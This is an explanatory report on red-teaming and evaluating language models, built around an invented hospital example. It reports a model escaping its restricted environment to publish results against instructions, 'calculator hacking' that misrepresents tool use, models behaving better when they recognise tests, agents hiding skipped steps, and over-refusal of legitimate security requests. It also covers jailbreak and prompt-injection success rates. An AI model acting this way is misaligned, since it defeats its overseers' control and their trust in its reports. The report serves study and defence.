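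Language models can supply some local detail themselves. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a fully automated system that produced over a million prompts in 44 languages, some for safety training and others for testing. For each language, the system generated a "cultural card" of local references and inserted them into some of the prompts. Prompts with these references exposed failures in leading open models that plain translations had missed. The cards can only draw on what the system's models learned in training, so they will omit any taboo the models never learned about.

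Choi and colleagues used language models with web search to list crimes and taboos specific to each of ten countries. Two people per country, who had each lived there for at least 15 years, then rejected invalid entries and ranked the rest. This is much less work than writing 5,500 test cases from scratch, but it misses any taboo the models didn't list. The hospital could use the same method and also ask its Tamil-speaking nurses what is missing from the list.

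Judge models are easier to check, because people can score a sample of the same replies. In the joint test, the judge and the human raters disagreed on 18.9% of the replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common disagreement, the reply began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. In Choi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 as the judge agreed with people on 82.9% of the replies to attacks and 87.6% of the replies in cultural scenarios, where it had the advantage of knowing which taboo to look for.

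A judge model that works well in English may also do worse in other languages and cultures. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,024 panels of three judge models on requests about weapons, terrorism and other serious threats. Each panel was scored by how well it matched human labels, with 1 as a perfect match. The panel that did best on the original English requests scored 0.882 on them but 0.754 on versions adapted to Korean language and context. Some of this drop is expected, because the best of 2,024 panels probably owed part of its English score to luck. A panel that included a Korean model did better across all versions.

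*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that researchers still mostly validate judge models only in English. The hospital could have a judge model score all its Tamil transcripts and ask two Tamil speakers to rescore a few hundred, including many that the judge had passed. One speaker would not be enough, because people from the same country can disagree, as the studies of raters in the United States showed.

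### Does the language gap persist in 2026?

English is no longer the safest language for every model. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2024 finding by Yue Deng and colleagues that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Lee and colleagues cite newer research in which some leading models gave more harmful replies in English than in lower-resource languages, though weaker models' limited abilities may explain part of the difference.

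In their own tests, Lee and colleagues also found less harmful content in Korean than in English for 12 of 14 models. The average difference was about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. But red teamers had refined the attacks in English, mostly against American models. Translation can spoil a carefully worded attack, so the comparison is biased in favour of Korean, much as replaying old attacks makes a new model look safer.

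Lee and colleagues therefore removed the tricks and sent the same harmful requests in one or two plain sentences. Closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 percentage points on average. Five open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4, complied more often in Korean, by 6.0 points. So the gap persists in some models that anyone can download, even though Korean has plenty of training text.

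The evidence for African languages is more worrying, though some of it comes from older models. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 18% of the time in English and 41% in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost no gap. *LSR* (2026) warns that a model 90% safe in English may comply with 45 to 65% of harmful requests in West African languages. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that safety training can degrade in low-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages.

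A low attack success rate can be misleading in a language the model understands poorly. Aya 101 looked 35 percentage points safer in Yoruba than in English, but mainly because it understood little Yoruba. Choi and colleagues also found that, among 27 models developed for particular countries, those with lower attack success rates tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent replies (r = −0.81). Suppose a model understands 28% of harmful requests in Yoruba and complies with half of those, for a success rate of 14%. If the next version understands 90% and still complies with half, the rate rises to 45%, although the safeguards are no worse. Testers should therefore count incoherent replies separately from refusals.

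Attacks built around local conditions still work on fairly recent models. In *XL-SafetyBench*, they succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 47.1% of cases on average, with 40.4% for the United States, 63.8% for the United Arab Emirates and 33.8% for Türkiye. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 30.4% for the United States and 78.4% for the Emirates. Each country had its own attacks, so language alone can't explain these differences, but they show that a developer can't predict one country's result from another's. Choi and colleagues also found that models that resist attacks well don't always notice local taboos, so closing the gap in translated tests would not solve the problem of missed taboos, such as the one about chrysanthemums.

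In Lee and colleagues' tests, some models also refused harmless requests up to about twice as often in Korean as in English, so the hospital should translate its ordinary requests as well as its attacks.

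## How does the place of use change which failures matter most?

If a language model gets a number wrong when it advises a patient, somebody may take ten times too much of a medicine. If it makes the same mistake in a computer program, the program may crash in testing, and a programmer may fix it before lunch. One way to compare such cases is to split the expected harm from each kind of failure into four factors:

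expected harm = how often the situation arises × chance of failure in that situation × severity × chance that nobody catches the failure in time.

An attack success rate at best estimates the second factor. The other three depend on the deployment context, so two deployments with the same test results may need different repairs.

### One model with two jobs

In an invented example, a hospital uses the same model both to advise patients and as a coding agent in its IT department. In tests, the model gives a wrong number in 1% of the replies that need one and follows 5% of the instructions that strangers hide in documents it reads. Severity is in arbitrary units.

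| | Arises per 1,000 uses | Chance of failure | Severity | Chance that nobody catches it | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice: wrong number | 200 | 1% | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| Advice: hidden instruction | 0.1 | 5% | 20 | 50% | 0.05 |
| Coding: wrong number | 200 | 1% | 5 | 10% | 1 |
| Coding: hidden instruction | 2 | 5% | 1,000 | 50% | 50 |

Hidden instructions are the main problem for the coding agent, because it regularly reads other people's code and has access to the hospital's passwords. Wrong numbers matter less there because the IT department's automated tests catch most of them. For the advice tool, wrong numbers matter far more than hidden instructions. Patients rarely paste in documents from strangers, and the tool can only answer questions, but a patient at home has only the leaflet in the box to check a number against.

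Suppose the supplier offers a second model that gives half as many wrong numbers but obeys twice as many hidden instructions. The expected harm from the advice tool would fall from about 50 to 25, while the coding agent's would rise from about 51 to 100. The hospital should switch to the second model for the advice tool and keep the current one for the coding agent.

The severities are value judgements, so the hospital should check whether its ranking would change if they were off by a factor of ten. It also needs to define the kinds of failure narrowly, because averaging severity and detection over all wrong doses would hide differences between them. For example, a pharmacist would probably notice a dose that is a hundred times the correct one but might miss one that is double.

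### What users flag

Testers may pay little attention to situations that often cause trouble in use. In Weidinger and colleagues' comparison, advice and recommendations made up 30% of the conversations that users had flagged (954 of 3,165) but less than 1% of the red-team conversations (88 of 11,626).

This evidence is only suggestive, because STAR's red teamers were given targets and users also flag answers that are merely unhelpful. The figures also don't show how common each topic was across all conversations with the chatbot. If 30% of those conversations were about advice, advice was no more likely than anything else to draw a complaint.

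Flags are least informative about failures that nobody catches. A patient who gets a plausible wrong dose doesn't know there is anything to flag, and a criminal who gets useful help has no reason to complain. The hospital can learn from complaints which situations come up, but it still needs a pharmacist to read conversations that nobody complained about.

### Clinicians test ChatGPT

In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025), 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals wrote 376 prompts based on realistic clinical work. Four versions of ChatGPT, all now old, each answered every prompt once. Medically trained reviewers judged 20.1% of the 1,504 responses inappropriate. The table gives results for four of the tasks, with the last two columns recalculated as shares of all responses.

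| Task | Inappropriate | Could harm a patient if followed | Revealed private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment plans | 16.1% | 7.4% | 0.9% |
| Checking facts | 23.9% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Communicating with patients | 20.7% | 3.2% | 5.4% |
| Summarising text | 22.7% | 4.7% | 4.1% |

Treatment plans had the lowest rate of inappropriate responses but the highest rate of potentially harmful ones. A developer who ranked the tasks by overall failure rate would start with fact-checking, where few of the failures were potentially harmful. The gap in potentially harmful responses between these two tasks is 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points if the responses are independent. The true margin is wider because all four versions answered the same prompts, so the responses are not independent.

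Some responses were failures only because of the setting. One participant asked GPT-4 for a sympathetic letter telling a patient that he had brain cancer, to be left in the lobby of the patient's workplace, and GPT-4 wrote it. The letter might have been acceptable in a sealed envelope, so a rater who saw only the letter could easily have approved it.

When asked to complete a medical note, ChatGPT also invented personal histories. It gave a fictitious White patient a supportive family and a love of gardening, and a Black patient a divorce and strained relationships with relatives. If this appeared in a real record, the next doctor might believe it. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that red teamers should put a product's own safety rules ahead of "abstract social biases or ethical principles". That is good advice if it makes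 testers define what counts as a failure. But a third of the inappropriate responses in the ChatGPT study involved bias, so a hospital that left bias out of its rules would miss many failures in ordinary clinical work.

Like other red-teaming results, the 20.1% isn't a failure rate for ordinary use. The study is more useful for comparing tasks and finding cases, such as the letter, that a general test would probably not include.

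### Long conversations about mental health

Most tests score one reply or a short exchange, but a conversation about mental health may go on for weeks. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that a user can deteriorate without receiving an overtly unsafe reply, for example by losing sleep or withdrawing from other people. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes how long-term comfort can gradually make somebody dependent on a chatbot. If the hospital's chatbot sends a lonely patient 300 kind and sensible replies, a judge that scores them one at a time may pass them all, even if the patient is becoming dependent on the chatbot.

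Models can also become less safe as a conversation continues. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese-language test of medical safety, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 5.5 over three turns. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that the safety of a model's first reply doesn't reliably predict how it behaves later.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusions and other psychological harm linked to their chatbot use. The researchers cut the conversations off after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and used a judge model to check the reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. In the main test, each model saw up to 20 messages. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, models' rate of failing to discourage self-harm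 rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

Not all conversations had 350 earlier messages to add, so the longer test may have contained harder cases. The earlier messages also included another chatbot's replies, which the new model may have imitated. Moore and colleagues tried to separate the two effects statistically and found that another 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points.

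Newer models did better than the chatbots in the original transcripts, but part of the apparent improvement arose because the researchers had chosen those conversations for their harmful replies. Most of the transcripts came from GPT-4o, yet when the researchers ran GPT-4o again, it showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of its replies, compared with 86.2% in the transcripts.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared published tests with real use of Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. On two of the four tests, Ash and several GPT-5 models scored close to 100%, so those tests could no longer distinguish them. On another, which asks 30 questions about suicide, Ash directly answered only 5% of those that clinicians considered very low in risk, while the GPT-5 models answered all of them. This caution may be sensible in an app for people in distress,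 but it would be a nuisance to a student writing an essay about public health.

The researchers then examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, where a separate classifier checks users' messages for signs of suicide risk or self-injury. A judge model found possible signs in 800 conversations, and the classifier had already flagged 456 of them. Clinicians read the rest and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash itself had given the user details of crisis services in 77 of those. It had not done so in the other three, which are about 4% of the confirmed risks that the classifier missed. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 11%.

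These figures estimate the last factor in the formula, the chance that nobody catches a failure. Tests of a model alone can't measure that chance. The figures are probably too optimistic, because clinicians never read conversations that the judge model had passed. Four of the six researchers also work for Ash's maker.

### Agents that use tools

An agent can do harm by combining steps that are harmless on their own. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent may be allowed to save a sensitive image and to send emails, but emailing that image to certain people would be harmful.

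Long tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something forbidden at each step, and the steps are independent, it has about a 50% chance of doing so at least once in 700 steps. A model that looks safe in short conversations may therefore be unsuitable for tasks that run all night.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that OpenAI's tests missed but that appeared when its staff used a new model for long tasks. In one case, the instructions for a public benchmark told participants to publish their results on a website, but OpenAI had told the model to share them only on Slack. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then published them. Earlier models had stopped when they met the same restriction. They might also have published the results if they had found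 a way out, in which case a test on them would have measured their lack of skill and persistence.

OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions and can stop the agent. The monitor makes it more likely that a failure is caught, even if the model fails as often as before. The hospital's coding agent could have a similar monitor, but it would help less with a chatbot when patients act on a reply within minutes.

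### When refusing is the failure

A defender who asks how a piece of malware works may use the same words as an attacker. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defended computer systems against professional attackers. The three models tested refused or gave only vague help 12.2% of the time. The rate was 43.8% for requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% for requests about analysing malware. All three models are now old, and the researchers identified refusals with a simple search for typical phrases.

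Models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention of permission, the refusal rate for the first group fell to 13.7%. But they rewrote only the requests that models had refused, and some of those would probably have succeeded on a second try without the change.

A general chatbot has good reason to distrust such statements, since attackers make them too. In a tool that only the hospital's security staff can log in to, the hospital has already checked who is asking. Let q be the share of requests that come from attackers, h the harm that refusing one of them prevents, and b the benefit that each legitimate user loses. Refusing is worthwhile only if

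q × h > (1 − q) × b.

If one request in 100 comes from an attacker, h has to be more than 99 times as large as b, and if it is one in 10,000, more than 9,999 times as large. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) also accounts for how often legitimate users are expected to make a request. In one of its examples, three leading models refused a request but agreed to it when the introduction was changed.

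A refusal prevents less harm if an attacker can get the answer elsewhere. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes tests in which the company Scale gave six models 1,849 prompts. The most permissive, an open-weight model, gave harmful help on 44% of them. Every leading closed model did so on under 16%, and the two best on under 1%.

Scale's graders score a request before they see the reply, so that a harmless answer doesn't make a malicious request look innocent. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium-level finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. *DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) introduces a benchmark for a similar problem in chemistry, where the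 same answer could serve either research or harm.

A refusal can do more harm when an agent is doing the work. A student whose question is refused can reword it, but an agent repairing a hospital's network at night may skip the refused step and report that it has finished. The hospital should therefore test both how often its agents encounter refusals and whether they report them.

### Is safety a property of the model?

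Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about misuse cannot be answered without a specified context. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline. Only the linked page, which the model is never shown, is malicious. A developer therefore could not stop the model from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing emails altogether.

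So a model that decides from the request alone will help some attackers and refuse some innocent users. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to sit where the attack happens, for example in filters that check incoming email. They still want red teaming to give early warning of what attackers can do with the best models.

They allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew it because a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still think refusing all such images is worthwhile, because legitimate users would lose much less than if the model refused to write emails. This comparison of harm and lost benefit is the same as in the inequality above, and it can justify safeguards in the model even when the model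 lacks context.

Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. The case for building safety measures into the model is stronger if the model has a capability that would be dangerous almost anywhere. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Oathout and colleagues cite a real case from 2025 in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the work.

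The hospital can make such a capability less relevant by giving its advice tool no access to other computers. The model's developer has to add up the expected harm from every product that uses the model, including any that criminals build. Safeguards in the model make failure less likely in all of those products if users can't remove them, while the hospital's filters protect only the hospital. So it makes sense for a developer to test for dangerous capabilities without a particular product in mind, and for the hospital to spend its testing time on doses.

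### Tests built from real conversations

A developer that already has users can test a new model on messages those users have written. OpenAI does this by removing identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations, cutting each one off after a user's message and having the new model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tests this method on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models. OpenAI used judge models to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. After each release, it used them to check real replies for the same misbehaviour and see whether its forecasts were right.

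OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 13 cases in which the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts predicted it in 7, about as many as tossing a coin would. The median error of the simulation's predicted rates was a factor of 1.5.

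For GPT-5.4, the simulation worked about as well over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour as simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better mainly when a rate changed a lot, and nobody knows in advance when that will happen. One forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real software, which engineers can reduce.

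The method can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated review of simulated replies would have found it before release. OpenAI ran that review only after release, so this one encouraging case does not show that the method reliably predicts failures.

Privacy limits what such a test can cover. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve models, and left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. It also left out traffic from the API, which other companies' products use to reach its models. If the hospital's chatbot uses the API, the sample includes none of its conversations with patients.

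The hospital could run its own version whenever its supplier offers a new model, but its conversations are medical records. For Moore and colleagues' test, software removed names and other identifiers, and then eight researchers checked the excerpts by hand. They could check excerpts of up to 20 messages but not the longer histories, which they did not release. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the longer versions, which revealed more failures. Removing details can also spoil a medical test, since a patient's rare disease may both identify them and confuse the chatbot.

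Outsiders can use public collections of conversations instead. The simulation was off by a factor of 2.44 on average when it used 100,000 conversations from one of these, WildChat, compared with 1.75 when it used OpenAI's own recent data. With WildChat, it identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, so it contains little of what people now do with agents.

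Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change things. The hospital can't let an untested agent repeat last month's work on real patient records. OpenAI had another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using the original transcript and a copy of the files. A judge model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

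OpenAI says it can't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Past conversations also can't show how people will use a new feature or how attackers will adapt. OpenAI therefore treats the method as an addition to red teaming, not a replacement.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of those from simulated use. The format often revealed that a transcript came from a test, for example because it looked like an exam question.

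A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily consider whether it is being tested while it works. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned this kind of evaluation in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

Suppose a model misbehaves 4% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 0.5% of the time when it thinks it is a test. If it recognises a share a of the situations as tests, the measured rate is

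a × 0.5% + (1 − a) × 4%.

If the model suspects a test 90% of the time during testing (a = 90%), the measured failure rate is 0.85%. In real use, where it suspects a test only 5% of the time, the failure rate is 3.8%, more than four times as high.

This can make a new version look safer than it is. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, signs of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one model's training. In the example, that increase alone would cut the measured rate by about a sixth.

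Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developers intend. Ivanov notes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research cited this awareness as a reason it could not assess Claude Opus 4.6 properly.

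Realistic tests reduce the problem, and simulated use came close to real use on all three of OpenAI's measures of awareness. The hospital's engineers can avoid obvious clues that a conversation is a test by using real patients' spelling, incomplete questions and the ordinary system prompt. They can also have clinicians score a random sample of conversations after release, using the same criteria as the tests. If wrong doses turn up in 1 of 1,000 test conversations but 5 of 1,000 real ones, the engineers should find out what the test left out before they trust its next result.

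## What do outside evaluators need, and what do laws require?

Many of the people who write red-teaming tests are computer scientists at the start of their careers. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people in eight countries who create or reuse collections of prompts for attacking language models. All had a background in computer science, 15 were PhD students and one was at high school. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, although one said only a professional could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate.

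The study provides little evidence about red teams inside companies, because the researchers looked for people who had published datasets or papers. Three of the 16 people they invited from industry agreed to take part. Even if the sample had been random, finding that none of 22 people worked with outside experts would be compatible with a true rate of up to 13%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

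Still, the choices these people make can spread to other datasets. Ten of the 22 reused existing datasets, usually along with their definitions of harm. One picked mostly requests about illegal acts because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. Another, who was working abroad, couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, since the law differed between the two countries. Nineteen studied only single prompts, not conversations. If the hospital's supplier tests its model on a dataset of single prompts, a good score may be weak evidence of how the model will respond to a frightened patient's tenth message.

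### Testing a chatbot for prejudice against yourself

South Koreans use *jibangdae* as a derogatory word for universities outside the Seoul area, whose graduates often face discrimination in hiring and dating. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 students and graduates of these universities to make chatbots express this prejudice. After a short lesson on AI bias and red teaming, each participant had 45 minutes to attack a chatbot, usually ChatGPT. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 unclear and 16 unsuccessful.

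Participants based many of their attacks on their own experiences. A private tutor had heard that parents in some areas only wanted tutors from prestigious universities, so he asked the chatbot for a scene in which a parent interviews a *jibangdae* graduate and gossips about him afterwards. The chatbot added its own insults, such as saying that the tutor looked shabby. Other participants felt uncomfortable when a reply resembled something they had heard in real life, and used that discomfort to decide where to push further.

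One participant said that people who haven't experienced the stereotype "can't ask deeper questions". That may be true, but no outsiders took part for comparison, and the STAR study found no clear difference in success between members of a group and outsiders. The participants also judged their own attacks, so their 63% success rate isn't comparable with STAR's rates.

Kim and colleagues gave participants the same questionnaires before and after the attacks. The table shows Cohen's d, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. For the last two rows, d is calculated by dividing the reported t statistic by √20, because there were 20 participants.

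| Measure | Change (d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | +1.08 | below 0.001 |
| Negative feelings | +1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | +0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem (regard for one's group) | −0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | −0.27 | 0.24 |
| Positive feelings | −0.08 | 0.71 |

The increases in distress and negative feelings are large and unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in collective self-esteem is much less certain, particularly since the researchers tested several measures and some would cross the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance.

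Kim and colleagues describe individual self-esteem as stable, and suggest that participants protected it by seeing their work as a contribution to their community. But with 20 people, the study is too small to show that individual and collective self-esteem changed differently. The margin of error on each change is about 0.47, so individual self-esteem could have risen by as much as 0.2 or fallen by as much as 0.74, which would be a bigger drop than the one measured for collective self-esteem.

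The study also had no comparison group. Participants rated the effort at 8.4 out of 10, so some of the distress may have come from doing a hard task under time pressure. Some may have come from reading hateful text, regardless of whom it targeted. To separate these effects, the researchers needed some people to prompt a chatbot for hateful text about a group they didn't belong to, and others to do an equally hard but harmless task. They also didn't follow up with participants, so nobody knows how long the distress lasted.

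Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend further support. They reported reactions including a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. With so few participants, the true share could be from 9% to 49%. One of the five never got a biased reply, but still felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to get a chatbot to call him inferior.

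Participants felt they had gained from the session, but the evidence for those gains is limited. In interviews, they described feeling proud, becoming more critical of AI, and wanting to protect others from it. One had previously thought of AI only as a source of help, never as something to attack. No questionnaire measured this sense of agency before and after the session, and the interviewers had just run the session themselves, so politeness may have influenced the answers. However, 14 of the 20 participants said that 45 minutes was too short, which is hard to explain as politeness.

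### Pay, screening, consent and support

If the hospital asks Black patients to test whether its chatbot dismisses their pain, it should pay them for their time, not for successful attacks. A bonus for each biased reply would give them a reason to carry on when they ought to stop. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour, and would have received the full amount even if they had stopped early. Kim and colleagues argue that pay should reflect emotional effort and the expertise that comes from experience. They recommend treating safe replies as achievements too, which would have helped the participant who never succeeded.

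Of the 117 people who expressed interest in the study, the researchers excluded seven whose answers to a questionnaire suggested symptoms of trauma, and gave them information about counselling. This screening is sensible, but it may exclude the people with the worst experiences, who could teach a red team a lot. The hospital could invite them to suggest scenarios without having to read the replies. The engineers shouldn't see people's answers to such a questionnaire, because they are health data.

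Kim and colleagues used the advertisement to warn people about offensive content, explained the risks again just before the session and let participants stop at any time. But most participants wanted to continue even though their distress had risen, so the right to stop isn't enough and the organiser should set a time limit. Participants also need to know how a language model produces offensive replies. One said that when the AI spoke, it felt "like the whole world is speaking to me". An insult from a chatbot will probably hurt more if the person takes it as the hidden opinion of society.

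During the sessions, researchers with training in counselling watched for signs of distress. Afterwards they offered a breathing exercise, talked the experience through with each participant and provided contacts for free counselling for a week. Kim and colleagues think that reactions may appear later than that, and that this much support will be difficult to provide on an industrial scale. Continuous red teaming makes the problem harder because the same people may return every few months. The Korean study measured the effect of only one session, and harm may not rise in proportion to the number of sessions. Until somebody measures the effect of repeated sessions, the hospital should rotate its testers and check on them between rounds.

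### What independent evaluators lack

The Korean participants at least had researchers to organise their work and take responsibility for it. Someone who tests a chatbot without any arrangement may face legal threats, lose access to the model, or have nobody to report flaws to. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper with 34 authors, proposes remedies for these problems. Longpre and Appel summarise its proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

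Outside evaluators face legal risk because terms of service may ban "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and a broad reading of such a ban covers much of red teaming. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, warns that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. For example, someone who shows that a chatbot gives worse advice to women hasn't broken into anything, so it is unclear whether this counts as security research.

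Some tests carry a more obvious legal risk. To check whether a system can produce sexual images of children, a tester may have to produce one, which is normally a crime. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such images. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, says the ban should not prevent legitimate red teaming to check compliance. This applies only where national law provides a defence, so a test that is lawful in one member state may be a crime in another.

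Access depends on the developer's goodwill. One of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees said that OpenAI had banned their lab's account after flagging its red-teaming work as a breach of the terms. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to independent evaluators.

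The remedy for both problems is a safe harbour, a developer's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. A developer can't make this promise for prosecutors or other companies, but it can remove the risk it creates. The promise should also cover account suspensions, since a researcher without an account can't test the system.

Outside evaluators also need to know where to send a finding. Suppose an independent pharmacist discovers that a hospital's chatbot confuses two brand names. The fault may lie with the hospital, the model's supplier or the company behind the drug-interaction database, and other hospitals may have the same problem. Longpre and Appel propose a standard flaw report that states which system the tester used and when, how to reproduce the fault, which policy it violates and how often it occurs. The pharmacist would send the report to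 a coordination centre, which would pass it on to everyone who needs to act.

A failure report is far more useful if it includes how often the failure occurs. An engineer who reads "It gave the wrong drug in 7 of 100 attempts" can work out how many times a regression test needs to replay the prompt, but can't work that out from a screenshot.

### What developers have adopted

Developers have been more willing to pay for reports of certain flaws than to protect everyone who looks for flaws. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that don't count as security bugs, such as a prompt injection that makes an agent leak a user's data. An injection must work at least half the time to qualify. This makes reports easy to check, but it excludes an attack that works one time in ten. A criminal who tried that attack on 1,000 people would still succeed against about 100.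 The bounty also excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may pay for other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy, so a report about the prejudice in the Korean study would probably earn nothing.

For biological risks, both OpenAI and Anthropic run separate programmes that people must apply to join. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak and gives accepted participants free access to a model for testing. But both companies require a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's participants may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it.

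Anthropic offers a narrower safe harbour. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), it promises not to take legal action against people who look in good faith for security holes in its websites and applications. The policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". The rules of Anthropic's public bounty, as of May 2026, also exclude jailbreaks and harmful replies. The company invites people to email it about these, but doesn't make clear whether the safe harbour protects those who do.

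In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, to waive some restrictions in its terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them over authorised work. The announcement lists customers, including Anthropic, but does not list any company that had adopted the safe harbour.

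There is less sign of the coordination centre. Anthropic's disclosure policy tells anyone who finds a flaw in several companies' services to report it to each company separately. The Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), a comparison by a group that campaigns for stricter control of AI, found no support for outside researchers at xAI or the Chinese developer Zhipu AI in July 2025.

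These bounty programmes mostly attract people who are already good at breaking models. OpenAI's network of outside red teamers is broader, but CyberScoop reports that the company chooses the members and decides when to call on them, in some cases for only five to ten hours a year. A patient who notices something odd about a chatbot's advice needs an easy way to report it, and none of the bounties was designed for such patients.

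### Duties and advice

Of the main official texts, only the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) create legal duties. The others are the EU's Code of Practice, the 2024 generative AI profile from the US standards agency NIST (AI 600-1), the framework that a US executive order called for in June 2026, and the Paris Call of November 2026. The six texts differ a good deal on whether to repeat tests and who should run them.

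| Text | Force | Repetition | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Duty | No schedule | Company staff or outsiders |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to compliance | Throughout the lifecycle | Qualified outsiders, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Duty | A report for each new or substantially modified model | Company must disclose its use of outsiders |
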